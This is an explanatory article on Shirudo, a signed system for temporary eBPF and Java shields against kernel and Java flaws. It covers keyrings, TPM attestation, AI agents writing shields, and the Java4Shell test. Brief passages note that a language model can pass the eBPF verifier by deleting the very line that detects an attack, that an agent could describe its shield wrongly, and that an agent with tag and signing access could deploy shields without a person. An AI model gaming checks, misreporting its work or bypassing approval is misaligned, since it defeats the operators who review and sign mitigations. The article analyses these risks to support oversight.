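Fastabend and colleagues plan to make fmod_ret available on more functions by changing how the kernel is built. This would probably help only machines that have restarted into a kernel built that way.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, an eBPF program also can't write directly to an arbitrary address in the kernel's memory, and it can call only the kernel functions that developers have opened to its type of program. These limits protect the kernel from faulty eBPF programs, but they also rule out most real repairs. A shield can't add a missing check in the middle of a function or restore a value that an attack has overwritten. So when Isovalent says that Shirudo can replace vulnerable code with fixed code, it probably means mainly code in applications.

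eBPF programs can attach to functions in an application as well as in the kernel, but they lack the information the application uses to interpret the data in its memory. From the kernel, a shield can detect that a search engine has opened a file or contacted another computer, but it can't easily determine whether an ordinary search or an attacker's command caused this. Java makes this even harder because the Java system recompiles code and moves data in memory while the application runs. For Java flaws, Shirudo changes the application's bytecode instead.

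## How does a machine decide which shields to trust?

A shield runs inside the kernel and can refuse other programs' requests, so a machine that accepted shields from anybody would be less safe than one with no shields. Before loading an upatch, a target must verify that the upatch came from its operator and that nobody changed it on the way.

Shirudo also has to protect the shields it has already loaded. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag both let an ordinary user become root, the administrator account, which can normally change anything on a Linux machine. An attacker who became root through one flaw could then remove the shields against all the others. Borkmann and Fastabend designed Shirudo to resist tampering by "untrusted root".

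### From the operator to the target

Suppose the shop's administrator has a tested shield for the kernel flaw, perhaps one that an AI agent wrote. The administrator lists the package's files in a build description called a Beefile. According to Fastabend and colleagues, the finished package holds the upatch, a manifest describing it, and any supporting files. The developers often include a reproducer, a program that triggers the flaw, for testing. Turning a reproducer into an exploit can take little extra work, so an operator might want to leave the reproducer out of packages for live servers.

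The operator then signs the upatch with a private key that only the operator holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the upatch's exact bytes.

Next, the operator publishes the package to an OCI registry, a store for software packages that follows the Open Container Initiative's standard. Many companies already run one for their own applications. In the developers' workflow, tagging a new version of the source code automatically builds and publishes the package. Their October slides also list other storage, such as Amazon's S3, but Bisi's late-November summary of the official documentation mentions only OCI registries.

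The web server initiates the connection to the registry, downloads the package and checks its digest and signature. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different one. The signature shows that the operator made the package, but an old, faulty version of the shield would also have a valid signature, so the server uses the digest to confirm that it has the version the operator wants now.

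If both are right, the target passes the upatch to the kernel, which checks the signature itself. Shirudo then records the load in the machine's TPM, a security chip. The operator can later compare its published packages with evidence signed by the chip, a process called attestation. Ordinary software, rather than the kernel, verifies Java upatches.

### The tree manifest

The tree manifest specifies which upatches a target loads, in what order, and when it removes them. The manifest is a list of operations that the operator can add to but not edit. Each entry adds or deletes one upatch and has a higher sequence number than the previous entry. It also has a selector, a condition that determines which machines the entry applies to. An entry that adds an upatch also gives the upatch's location and digest.

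The shop's manifest might end with these three invented entries:

| Number | Operation | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Add shield A | Kernel build 7c1e |
| 42 | Add shield B | All machines |
| 43 | Delete shield A | Kernel build 7c1e |

The web server runs kernel build 7c1e and has already processed entry 41, so shield A is running. At its next check, it finds that the list now goes up to entry 43. It downloads and loads shield B, then removes shield A. The shop's mail server runs a different build, so it skips entries 41 and 43 and loads only shield B.

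The build ID identifies one compiled kernel. Kernels with the same version number can have different build IDs, for instance because two distributions compiled them with different settings. Fastabend and colleagues call the build ID "critical" for upatches that put a kprobe partway through a function, because the right position depends on the build.

Selecting by build ID is also useful when the shop restarts into the patched kernel, because the build ID changes and the old shield no longer applies. But the old shield also stops applying if the new kernel still lacks the patch. The operator then has to add an entry for the new build, or the restart will leave the machine unprotected.

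To undo an entry, the operator appends the opposite one. The full history stays in the list, so the operator can work out which shields a machine should have had on any date.

The sequence numbers should also help a target recognise an old copy of the manifest. If the web server has reached 43 and the registry offers a list ending at 41, the list is missing entries. The numbers don't help if an attacker withholds new entries, because a list that stops at 43 looks the same whether or not entry 44 exists. The operator would have to notice that the machine had fallen behind.

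False delete entries would be more dangerous, since they could remove the shields from a whole fleet without anyone forging a package. Fastabend and colleagues want the kernel to verify a signature for every operation, which would include deletions.

### What the kernel checks

Linux has been able to check signatures on eBPF programs since 2025, when Singh added the feature. The software that loads a program supplies a signature and chooses a keyring, which is a set of public keys the kernel uses to check the signature. The kernel rejects a program with a bad signature but still loads one with no signature, so that existing software keeps working.

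Signing a shield is harder than signing an ordinary file because the shield's bytes change between the operator's computer and the target's kernel. *BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the positions of data in memory differ from one kernel to the next, and that each of the program's maps gets a new reference number every time software creates it. These values become part of the program's instructions, so the final version doesn't exist until the target loads it, and the operator can't sign it in advance.

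The kernel developers got around this by having the operator sign a different program, a loader that is itself a small eBPF program. The operator's tools produce the loader and put the shield, along with the information needed to adapt it, into a map that is sent with the loader. Neither the loader nor the map's contents change on the way, so one signature can cover both. After the kernel checks the signature, the loader runs, adapts the shield to that kernel and loads it.

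An attacker might try to swap the shield after the kernel has checked the signature. To prevent this, the software that prepares the load first freezes the map so ordinary programs can't write to it. The map is also tied to the loader's digest, so no other eBPF program can use it. If the loader tries to use a map that the signature doesn't cover, the kernel refuses to load it.

The kernel labels each eBPF program unsigned or verified but doesn't act on the label by itself. Shirudo enforces a rule based on the label, using a BPF LSM program at the hook that the kernel calls whenever something tries to load eBPF code. The pseudocode below simplifies an example from the kernel documentation and adapts it for an operator with a single keyring.

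```
at hook bpf_prog_load:           # something wants to load an eBPF program
    if the request comes from inside the kernel:
        allow                    # a signed loader is installing its shield
    if the program has no valid signature:
        refuse
    if the key is not in the operator's keyring:
        refuse
    allow                        # the verifier still has to accept it
```

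The first test exists because the shield has no signature of its own. The shield passes because the kernel has already verified the loader that is installing it.

The verifier can still reject a program that passes these tests, because it checks the loader and then the shield like any other eBPF program. According to the documentation, a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". If the operator signs a badly written shield, the kernel will treat it as genuine.

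Fastabend and colleagues also say that kernel signing recently gained support for ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The rule applies to all eBPF software on the machine, not just shields. According to Bisi, Shirudo's documentation says that after the boot-time setup, only signed loaders can load eBPF programs from ordinary software. Many monitoring and networking products load their own eBPF programs. A company that uses one would presumably need a signed version or need to start it before the restriction takes effect.

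### Setting up trust at boot

An attacker who can choose the keyring can make a signature check useless. Kernel developers argued about this in a 2025 mailing-list thread on signing BPF programs with bpftool. One participant objected that nothing protected the choice of keyring, so anyone who altered a program between maker and user could change that choice too. Another replied that an attacker able to alter such software would already be causing "other issues", and that signed eBPF programs made little sense without a trusted system to run them on.

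Borkmann has since written a kernel patch that adds a keyring just for eBPF programs. According to its description, the existing keyrings were unsuitable because changing a key in the kernel's own keyrings can mean rebuilding the kernel, and a keyring chosen by the loading software "carries no trust on its own". The new keyring lets the operator add a key at startup and then prevents anyone from adding another.

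A Shirudo target starts up in this order:

1. The kernel starts with the option `bpf.keyring_unsealed=1`, which leaves the BPF keyring open. Without this option, the kernel seals the keyring while it is empty, and nobody can add a key.
2. The program that starts other software on most Linux systems, systemd, adds the operator's public key and seals the keyring. Adding the key is called enrolment.
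3. Shirudo loads its BPF LSM program, which from then on controls every request to the kernel's eBPF facility, whether it comes from root or an ordinary user.
4. Shirudo loads the upatches.

The kernel ignores the BPF keyring until it contains a key and is sealed. If systemd failed to seal the keyring, an attacker who later became root could in principle add their own key and seal it. The operator therefore needs to know that enrolment succeeded.

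A companion patch by Borkmann deals with software that tries to avoid the BPF keyring. Once the machine has started with the boot option, the kernel refuses any keyring that the loading software supplies, even if enrolment failed. The kernel relies on the boot option because no program can change it while the machine is running. If enrolment fails, the operator's shields won't load, but neither will programs signed with an attacker's key, unless someone else completes the enrolment.

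The patch leaves the kernel's own keyrings available, so a program signed with a key that came with the kernel could still pass the kernel's signature check. Shirudo's LSM program can reject it because it can check both which keyring the kernel used and whether the signature was valid.

A machine that starts without the option can still use keyrings supplied by the loading software. Borkmann kept this so people could install signed software on a running system before enrolling its key. Fastabend and colleagues use it for what they call "staging mode". This mode is convenient for trying out a shield but offers little protection against root, who can supply a different keyring.

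Sealing the keyring also makes keys harder to replace, because adding one then means restarting the machine, which shields are supposed to make less urgent. The keyring can hold several keys, so an operator could enrol a spare at startup.

All of this depends on the earlier stages of startup, because someone who can change the boot options or the files that systemd uses at that point can enrol a different key at the next restart. The usual defence is secure boot, in which each stage checks the next before running it. Root may also be able to load a kernel module, which is not an eBPF program and doesn't pass through Shirudo's hook. An operator who distrusts root has to restrict modules separately.

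### Labels on Shirudo's files

An attacker who can't load an eBPF program may still be able to delete one. Each shield's pinned attachment, called a link, appears as a file that root can delete on an ordinary machine.

Shirudo protects its files with the label `security.bpf.shirudo`. The label is an extended attribute, a small named value that Linux stores with a file. It is on the Shirudo program, everything the program keeps in `/var/lib/shirudo`, including upatches, and the links of all active shields. The BPF LSM program lets only labelled programs use labelled files. It also stops unlabelled programs from adding or changing the label, since an attacker could otherwise label their own tools.

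Suppose an attacker with root access to the web server tries to delete the link for shield B. The kernel calls Shirudo's LSM program, which finds the label on the link but not on the delete command, and blocks the deletion even though the attacker is root.

Shirudo identifies protected files by a label on the file itself rather than by a list of names, because a file in Linux can have several names and an attacker can create more. The label applies whichever name the attacker uses.

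The developers had to add kernel support for extended attributes on the file system that holds the links. These attributes disappear along with the links when the machine restarts, so Shirudo has to set them again.

They also removed a weakness in how new files got their labels. Previously, a file got its label a moment after it was created, and another program could open it in between. The kernel can now let an eBPF program copy the directory's label to a new file before any other program can see the file.

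### The TPM record

The labels are meant to stop tampering, while the TPM provides evidence if it happens anyway. The chip has a set of registers, each of which holds one value. Software normally can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new event, and the chip then calculates the next value:

new value = hash(old value joined with hash of event)

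Each value therefore depends on every event so far and their order. Shirudo also keeps an event log, a readable list that it only adds to. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the value in the chip.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces values of up to 78 digits, so the example below uses a simpler rule: multiply the register's old value by 31, add a number for the event, and keep the last three digits. The register starts at 0. The event numbers are 417 for loading shield A, 902 for loading B and 655 for unloading A.

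| Event | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Load A | 0 × 31 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| Load B | 417 × 31 + 902 = 13,829 | 829 |
| Unload A | 829 × 31 + 655 = 26,354 | 354 |

Suppose an attacker unloads shield A, then deletes the last entry from the log to hide the unloading. The remaining entries produce 829, but the chip's register holds 354. Deleting "load B" instead would give 582, and swapping the first two entries would give 404. The attacker can't change the register back to 829 because the chip can only add new events to it.

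With three-digit values, the attacker could fairly quickly invent a different set of events that also ended at 354. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

In October, Fastabend and colleagues listed three kinds of event that extend the register: starting Shirudo, loading an upatch and unloading one. In November, Bisi's account of the documentation added manifest operations and changes of key. With these additions, an investigator can see both a shield's removal and the manifest entry that led to it.

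Shirudo checks the chain before each operation. If the chain doesn't match, Shirudo refuses the operation, loads nothing and treats the machine as tainted. This is stricter than measured boot, the more familiar use of the same registers. LF Edge, a Linux Foundation project for computing outside central data centres, says measured boot records each stage of startup but lets the machine continue regardless. An outside server can examine the record later and decide whether to trust the machine.

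By refusing to continue, Shirudo avoids building on a record that somebody may have falsified, but a machine that may be under attack gets no new shields until somebody investigates. Existing shields presumably keep working, since refusing a new operation doesn't detach them. An attacker with access to the chip could probably cause a mismatch on purpose by extending the register with a meaningless event. That would block new shields but also reveal that something was wrong.

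### Attestation

An attacker who controls the kernel could make the machine's own check report a match. The operator can get better evidence from the TPM, a chip that signs the register's value with a key that stays inside it, so software on the machine can't forge the result. The operator repeats the calculation from the event log, compares the answer with the signed value, and checks that it published the shields in the log.

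Other systems already use this kind of evidence. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation tool Keylime, describes raising an alert when somebody changes a machine without permission, and releasing the key to encrypted data only after the machine passes its checks. With Shirudo, an operator could in principle withhold customer data from any server that has not loaded a particular shield. The documentation also warns that the security of an attestation service "depends heavily on the particular deployment".

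Even correct evidence covers only the events that software reported to the chip. An attacker with full control of the kernel might disable a shield in memory without recording anything, and the log and the register would still match. So attestation can show which shields Shirudo loaded and removed in the normal way, but it can't prove that each one still works or has ever blocked the exploit.

### What the kernel still lacks

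Several of these protections needed new kernel code. Targets still required special kernel patches at launch, according to Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026). Fastabend and colleagues also listed functions that were missing altogether in October.

The most important gap comes at the end of loading, where the signature doesn't cover the last two steps. The signed loader loads the shield into the kernel, then hands it back to ordinary software, which attaches it to a hook and pins the link. With a kprobe, that software also chooses the exact position in the kernel. If somebody tampered with the software, it could attach a correctly signed shield in the wrong place or not attach it at all. The labels reduce this risk by protecting the Shirudo program that carries out these steps, but they don't give the kernel a signed instruction to check.

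The developers want the signed loader itself to attach and pin a shield, and to detach and unload it, so that signatures cover the shield from arrival to removal.

Signed loaders also don't yet work with every type of eBPF program. One example from the slides is struct_ops, which lets eBPF code supply a set of functions to part of the kernel, such as the part that decides how fast to send network traffic. This limit probably matters less for simple shields than for the broader uses Shirudo's makers have in mind.

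eBPF programs can already read and change the labels through a file's directory entry, but the equivalent functions for open files are incomplete. The developers also want to use fmod_ret more widely and to label control groups, which Linux uses to manage containers' resources.

### Delivery without a background process

Shirudo has no permanently running process and, according to Bisi, no open port. A port is a numbered network address where a program accepts connections from other machines.

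The target has no open port, so an attacker has fewer ways in. A program that accepts connections has to handle whatever arrives, and an attacker could exploit a bug in that code. The target starts every connection itself, so a company can leave its firewall closed to incoming traffic. The software that downloads packages still handles outside data, but only while it is running and only from the registry it contacted.

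The drawback is that the operator can't send a shield to a machine as soon as the shield is ready. The machine has to check the manifest, and something such as a scheduled task has to start that check. If the web server checks every ten minutes, a new shield waits five minutes on average and ten at most. With hourly checks, the average wait is half an hour. Checking more often puts more load on the registry. For example, 10,000 machines make about 17 requests a second if they check every ten minutes, and 1,000 a second if they check every ten seconds.

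These delays are short compared with the 26 to 30 hours that Cloudflare needed for Copy Fail, but they matter more when a shield is faulty. The operator can add a delete entry at once, but every target keeps running the shield until its next check. An administrator who needs to remove it sooner has to do so on each machine, and the labels require them to use Shirudo. Bisi says the pull-based design suits controlled infrastructure but "requires operational design".

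Shirudo also sends data back to the operator through an outside collector, using OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring. An eBPF program first copies the data from a shield's maps into a simple block of memory. Because this program runs inside the kernel, it can use the same locks as the shield and avoid reading a value halfway through a change. A short Lua script then translates the block and sends it. The example in the developers' slides reports how many network connections a shield has allowed and denied. An operator could use these figures to spot a shield that was blocking ordinary customers.

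An attacker with root might still interfere with the scheduled checks or the script, so the developers also added a way for eBPF programs to send network messages directly from the kernel. They suggest using it for alerts, status reports, and a regular "keepalive" message. If a machine's keepalive messages stop, the operator knows to investigate, even if the attacker has blocked every other report.

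## What do the AI agents do, and what is left to people?

A signature shows that an operator approved a shield, but the shield's quality depends on the work done before signing. Shirudo's makers want AI agents to do most of that work. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) call an agent "working in a close loop with the operator" the "natural author" of live mitigations. Cisco says that agents "do the legwork" while "people keep the keys".

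### From an advisory to a signed shield

Copy Fail came before Shirudo, but it can illustrate the intended process. Suppose an operator had asked an agent for a shield against it.

The agent starts by reading the kernel's mailing lists and code history. According to Cisco, as summarised in *OpenAI and Cisco Release Shirudo, an Open-Source Tool for Temporary Linux Shields* (KBY Technologies, 2026), it also reads vendors' disclosures and traces each flaw to the machines it affects. For Copy Fail, the fix in the kernel's public source would have led the agent to the module algif_aead and the 2017 change.

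Next, the agent builds a reproducer, which here could be a small program that opens an AF_ALG socket, triggers the faulty write, and checks whether a protected file has changed in memory. A careful agent would run it on two test machines, one with the fix and one without. If the file changes only on the unpatched machine, the reproducer is probably testing the right flaw. This comparison isn't possible when nobody has written a patch yet.

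The agent then chooses a hook and writes the shield. The shield could block the attack when a program creates the socket or when the program binds it. If the verifier rejects the shield, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Once the shield loads, the agent reruns the reproducer, which should now fail. It also runs ordinary programs, including harmless ones that use AF_ALG, such as cryptsetup.

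After that, the shield can run on live machines in monitoring mode, where it records the requests it would refuse but lets them through. Cloudflare got similar information from a separate program that logged which software used AF_ALG. Finally, the operator looks at the results, approves the shield and signs it.

The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step | Who does it | Evidence at launch |
|---|---|---|
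| Read the advisory or fix | Agent | The makers describe it |
| Build a reproducer | Agent | OpenAI demonstrated this on kernel flaws in a separate project |
| Choose a hook and write the program | Agent | The makers demonstrated it with hundreds of detectors and a Java shield |
| Test against the exploit and normal traffic | Agent | The makers demonstrated it in controlled tests |
| Run in monitoring mode | Agent and security team | The makers describe it |
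| Approve and sign | Operator | The makers require it |
| Package, publish, check, load and record | Shirudo | The published software does it |

The published software treats a shield the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. In Isovalent's getting-started lab, an engineer or security team writes the upatch, and Shirudo's tools handle the remaining steps. So a company could use Shirudo without any AI.

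Some of the best evidence of what agents can do concerns reproducers, the test programs a shield needs. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI ran a prototype pipeline in mid-October 2026, using a cybersecurity model it had not yet released. The pipeline reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. The run cost about $1.2 million in API credits, or roughly $700 per reproduced vulnerability. Human researchers reviewed the output and reported the findings with patches. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that an agent can often build a reproducer.

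The makers' claims about speed mostly concern deployment. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, writes that agents can deploy signed shields "in milliseconds". That can only be the time it takes to load a finished shield on a machine that already has it. Testing, monitoring and approval take additional time.

### Policies or code?

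Tetragon, Isovalent's tool from 2022, already let people block behaviour without writing eBPF programs. An administrator writes a policy, which is a text file that names a hook, some conditions and an action. Tetragon's own eBPF programs then carry it out. A policy against Copy Fail might look like this, in simplified form:

```
when a program calls:     socket
and the socket type is:   AF_ALG
unless the program is:    cryptsetup or iwd
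then:                     refuse the call
```

Shirudo has no policy language. Isovalent's developers first gave AI agents tools made for people, such as consoles and policy languages, and concluded that these tools limited the agents. Isovalent argues that people need abstractions that hide the machine's details, but that an agent "doesn't mind reverse engineering several million lines of assembly code". The company calls code the agents' "natural language". Thomas Graf, Cisco's chief technology officer for security, also considers policy languages too slow for agents, according to Wheatley.

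The developers organised the software to suit agents too. Fastabend and colleagues say that Shirudo's tools accept and return structured data, and that its source code consists of "small gadgets" so that an agent can keep the relevant parts in view.

The best argument for code is that it can express more than a policy. The flaw in the shop example depends on a certain sequence of requests, so a shield has to remember a program's earlier requests. An eBPF program can store these in a map, but a policy can do so only if the designers of its language planned for it. The same limit applies to a check that adds a position to a length and compares the total with the size of a buffer. Each new kind of flaw might need a new feature in the language, which somebody would have to write and release first.

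The argument about speed is weaker. An agent can write four lines of policy at least as quickly as it can write a program, and writing was only part of Cloudflare's response.

Policies are also enough for some flaws, as the Copy Fail example suggests. Isovalent's staff have promoted them for this purpose. Liz Rice, who co-wrote the Shirudo launch post, is scheduled to give a talk called *Protecting Before The Patch with eBPF* at QCon London in April 2027. According to the abstract, which appears to predate the launch, she will show how Tetragon policies can protect a system until its owner rolls out a patch. Cisco's Live Protect, which mitigates vulnerabilities in the company's products, also relies on Tetragon.

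Isovalent bases its case on its experience with early agents. A direct test would give the same agents the same set of flaws, once with policies and once with code, and count the flaws blocked and the harmless requests refused each time.

The main drawback of code is the extra work for the person who has to approve it. Anyone who knows Tetragon can read the four lines above and see what they block. To review a program, the approver has to follow every branch and every function it calls, and know eBPF well enough to notice what is missing.

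A policy language also limits what a mistake can do, because a policy can only combine conditions and actions that the language's designers included. But the example policy would still refuse nearly every socket on the machine if its second line were missing, and the verifier wouldn't catch such a mistake in a program either.

An experienced reviewer may be able to check a program for a simple flaw nearly as fast as a policy. Cloudflare's program for Copy Fail, for example, made only a few comparisons. The small gadgets could also help if reviewers examined each one carefully and agents then reused them unchanged. Programs are hardest to check for flaws that a policy can't express, which is also where the extra power of code is most useful.

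### How well do language models write eBPF programs?

Isovalent claims that agents are very good at generating code, but they may not be good at writing eBPF, which has unusual rules. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2024, when a team introduced Kgent, an agent that uses a language model to write eBPF programs. A more recent study is *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

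Zheng and colleagues searched programming forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests and collected 235 programs that the verifier had rejected. Of these, 191 contained a mistake. The most common was using a number as a position or length without limiting its range. Others included reading a network packet without checking its length on every path and using a pointer that might be empty. Ten of the twelve types of mistake were specific to eBPF, so experience with ordinary C is only partly useful.

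In the other 44 cases, the source code was correct. One program worked out where a packet's data began, checked that the packet was long enough, and then read from it. The compiler rearranged these steps and hid the check from the verifier, which reported an error at the read even though that line was correct. For this reason, the verifier's messages are often a poor guide to what went wrong, and the most common one had nine different causes.

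The researchers then gave three language models 75 rejected programs to repair. A repair had to compile, pass the verifier, and pass two more tests. One checked that the program worked, and the other checked that it still did what its source code intended. With the verifier's ordinary log and a single attempt, the two larger models had these results:

| Result | Qwen3.6 27B | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
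| Did not compile | 3 | 1 |
| Failed the verifier | 19 | 10 |
| Failed the functional test | 9 | 11 |
| Failed the test of the program's meaning | 22 | 25 |
| Correct | 22 | 28 |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, repaired none.

On this benchmark, the verifier accepted 64 of GLM 5.2's 75 repairs, but 36 of those 64 failed a later test, so an operator could not have relied on acceptance as a sign of quality. A model can satisfy the verifier by changing what the program does, for instance by deleting the line that caused the error. In a shield, that line might be the one that detects the attack.

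The success rates probably understate what Shirudo's agents can do. The study tested no leading closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's Codex, and an agent can try many times. A second attempt, with information about the first failure, raised GLM 5.2's score from 28 to 47. In the makers' own experiment with 489 vulnerabilities, the verifier was the final obstacle for only 34 of the AI-written detectors. The study's tasks differ from Shirudo's, though, because repairing someone else's program doesn't require choosing a hook or understanding a vulnerability.

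Better error messages also helped. Zheng and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that uses the log to find where the program lost the information the verifier needed. Given this explanation instead of the raw log, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 programs on the first attempt, up from 22, and GLM 5.2 also repaired 38. An agent's success therefore depends on its tools as well as its model, which supports the makers' decision to design Shirudo's output for agents.

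The verifier can also make good code harder to review. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, studied 72 changes that developers had made to get programs past the verifier. All the original programs were safe. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up a program that was too large for the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC had to split it into seven programs. In Cilium, a networking project that Isovalent created, developers resorted to assembly code. An agent that keeps rewriting a shield until it loads may produce similar code, and the approver then has to read the version that passed the verifier rather than the clearest one.

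### What does a passed test establish?

If the reproducer works without the shield and fails with it, the shield has stopped that reproducer on that kernel. Attackers can change their exploits, so the result is weaker evidence that the shield will stop the next one. A Copy Fail shield that looked for the exact bytes in the published exploit could pass this test, and an attacker could get past it by changing a few of them. A shield that refuses unapproved AF_ALG sockets would pass the same test and also stop the altered exploit. Because both shields can pass, somebody has to look at what the shield blocks.

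The test is also less independent when one agent writes both the shield and the reproducer. If the agent misunderstands the flaw, it may write a reproducer for some other fault and a shield against that fault. The test would then pass while the real flaw stayed open. Running the reproducer on a patched kernel or testing the shield with an exploit from another source would catch many such errors.

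Tests with normal traffic raise a different problem, because harmful side effects may be rare. Suppose a shield wrongly refuses one ordinary request in 3,000. The chance that it passes a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests is

(1 − 1/3,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.37

So this faulty shield would pass more than a third of the time. On a site with 30,000 requests a day, it would turn away about ten a day. A test of 30,000 requests would almost certainly expose the fault, but only if the sample resembled the site's real traffic. An agent writing test requests may leave out the unusual ones that real customers send.

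Monitoring mode deals with this by using real traffic, but it takes time. An hour of monitoring on a Tuesday would miss a backup that runs on Sundays. Monitoring also can't show how a program would react to a refusal, because the shield doesn't refuse anything in this mode. The program might try another method and carry on, or it might crash.

### What can an approver judge in minutes?

According to several reports, a person has to approve each shield. Zorz writes that an operator does this before the shield goes live, and Goodtech's *OpenAI et Cisco lancent Shirudo* (2026), in the French technology press, describes human validation as mandatory. None of the reports explains how thorough the review has to be.

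With a clear summary from the agent, an approver could probably check the following for the Copy Fail shield in a few minutes:

- The shield refuses AF_ALG sockets to every program that isn't on a list.
- The reproducer worked before the shield was active and failed afterwards.
- In monitoring mode, the shield would have refused certain programs, which the log names.
- The manifest applies the shield to the right machines and has a plan for removing it.

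The third point matters most because it shows whether the list is complete. The approver should also compare the summary with the code, since an agent could describe its program wrongly.

An approver can't quickly rule out a second route to the faulty code, or confirm that a shield attached partway through a kernel function is in the right place. Even Cloudflare's engineers needed most of a day to test their shield. An approver who decides in minutes is therefore relying mostly on the agent's tests.

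People also have to decide whether a mitigation is worth its side effects, because tests can't. Fastabend and colleagues write that this decision "requires human judgment". In the shop, the owner might accept a shield that disables an unused feature but refuse one that sometimes interrupts payments. An agent can estimate how often payments would fail, but the owner has to decide how much risk of a break-in would justify those failures.

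The number of shields affects how much attention people can give each one. If the kernel's developers fix about 33 CVEs a day and every one led to a shield, reviewing each for ten minutes would take five and a half hours a day. Most of those flaws are in code that a given company doesn't run. If attackers exploited 1.4% of kernel flaws, as they do across all software, only about one every two days would need urgent attention. Nobody can be sure in advance which flaws those will be, so an operator who lets an agent choose is delegating an important decision.

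Shirudo can't enforce human approval by itself. The kernel accepts a signature from an automated system just as it accepts one that a person authorised after reading the code. Frontier mentions "human or policy-based approval", which would let a company approve some shields by rule. A new version tag automatically starts the build and publication, so an agent with permission to create tags could put a shield into production on its own if the build system also held the signing key. A company that wants a person to decide has to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key or triggering its use.

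## What happened in the Java4Shell test?

For the launch test, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a shield against Java4Shell, a flaw in Java that had become public six days earlier. This Java shield, which contained no eBPF, blocked an attempt to exploit the flaw in a running copy of the search engine Elasticsearch.

### A missing lower limit in Java's Base64 decoder

Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) is a mistake in how Java decodes Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text. Base64 uses 64 characters, so each one carries six bits, and four characters carry three bytes. For example, the three-byte word "Cat" becomes "Q2F0", and decoding turns those four characters back into three bytes. Software uses Base64 for logins, file uploads and network messages, according to *Java4Shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that found the flaw.

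The flaw is in OpenJDK, the most widely used Java runtime (the software that runs Java programs). OpenJDK normally checks a program's memory accesses, which prevents most flaws of this kind, but parts of OpenJDK itself are written in languages without those checks. On some processors, it replaces its ordinary decoding method with hand-written machine code, called an intrinsic, that handles many characters at once.

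Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, traces the flaw to a counter that tracks how many bytes the decoded result should contain. The machine code sometimes subtracts from this counter near the end of a text without checking that it stays at zero or above. Certain malformed texts push it below zero, and the code then writes about 62 bytes past the end of the memory reserved for the result.

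Lemire (2026) points out in *Java4Shell* that a correct decoder rejects such a text. According to Calif, Java eventually rejects it, but by then the write may have damaged neighbouring data. An attacker who carefully controls the damage can read secrets from memory or run their own commands on the server.

Calif reports that one of its researchers, Quang Luong, found the flaw in an hour with the help of AI and had a working exploit two hours later. The AI use cost less than $200.

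### Which software was exposed?

Condon, citing OpenJDK's advisory of 17 November, lists Java versions 17, 21, 25 and 27 as affected. Intruder's *CVE-2026-114938* (2026) reproduces Oracle's description, which adds a performance edition of Java 8. To be vulnerable, a machine also needs a processor with particular instructions for handling large blocks of data, which certain Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC server processors have. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) warns that the same application can therefore be safe on one machine and exploitable on another. The problem is in the Java runtime, so checking an application's libraries won't reveal it.

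Calif took over servers running these applications in their default configurations:

| Attacker needs no account | Attacker must log in first |
|---|---|
| Keycloak | Elasticsearch |
| Atlassian Jira | Apache Kafka |
| Atlassian Confluence | Apache Solr |
| JFrog Artifactory | Gerrit |
| Jenkins | Spinnaker |
| PingFederate | |

The list is incomplete, since any Java program that decodes text from a stranger may be exposed. Calif also describes another researcher's exploit that works in the opposite direction, with a malicious server attacking a Java program that connects to it.

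Calif scores the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale, while Oracle gives it 8.1 on an older version and calls it "difficult to exploit". Condon of VulnCheck agrees that the flaw is real but considers it hard to exploit and thinks the advance publicity looked like marketing. Calif says that no universal exploit exists, because the steps depend on how each application uses Base64. An attacker therefore can't simply reuse the Jira exploit against Jenkins, but a skilled team with AI can evidently build an exploit for a particular application in hours.

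Oracle released a patch on 17 November, the day Calif published its findings, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). The next day, a French government notice, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Oracle Java SE* (2026), directed users to Oracle's bulletin. Suppliers that build on OpenJDK then had to release their own versions. *Java security patches*, by the cloud host Upsun, shows that by 19 November the company had patched its Java 21 image, a ready-made copy of the software for customers, but had only mitigated the flaw in its Java 25 image. BellSoft released a fixed version of one of its Java toolkits on 24 November, according to its release announcement (Zhelezniakov, 2026).

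When OpenAI and Cisco announced their test on 23 November, a patch existed but many machines weren't running it. Owners could also set an option that works around the flaw, according to Intruder's automated summary. Installing a patch or setting an option like this normally requires restarting the Java application, but not the whole machine.

### The test and the 22 milliseconds

The team ran the test on Elasticsearch 9.5.5. According to Zorz, Codex generated a shield that added an input check to Java's Base64 decoder, and the team attached it to the running Elasticsearch process. They did this before trying the exploit, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026). The shield rejected the attempt, and Elasticsearch kept running.

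According to the test's log, the shield made its first rejection 22 milliseconds after the testers attached it. This gap depends largely on when they sent the exploit, so it doesn't measure how long Shirudo needs to respond to a new flaw. It does suggest that the shield began working almost as soon as they attached it.

Zorz doesn't say how long Codex took to write the shield or how long the team spent testing it. Those figures would be useful to compare with the three hours Calif took to find the flaw and write an exploit.

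### How a running Java program accepts new code

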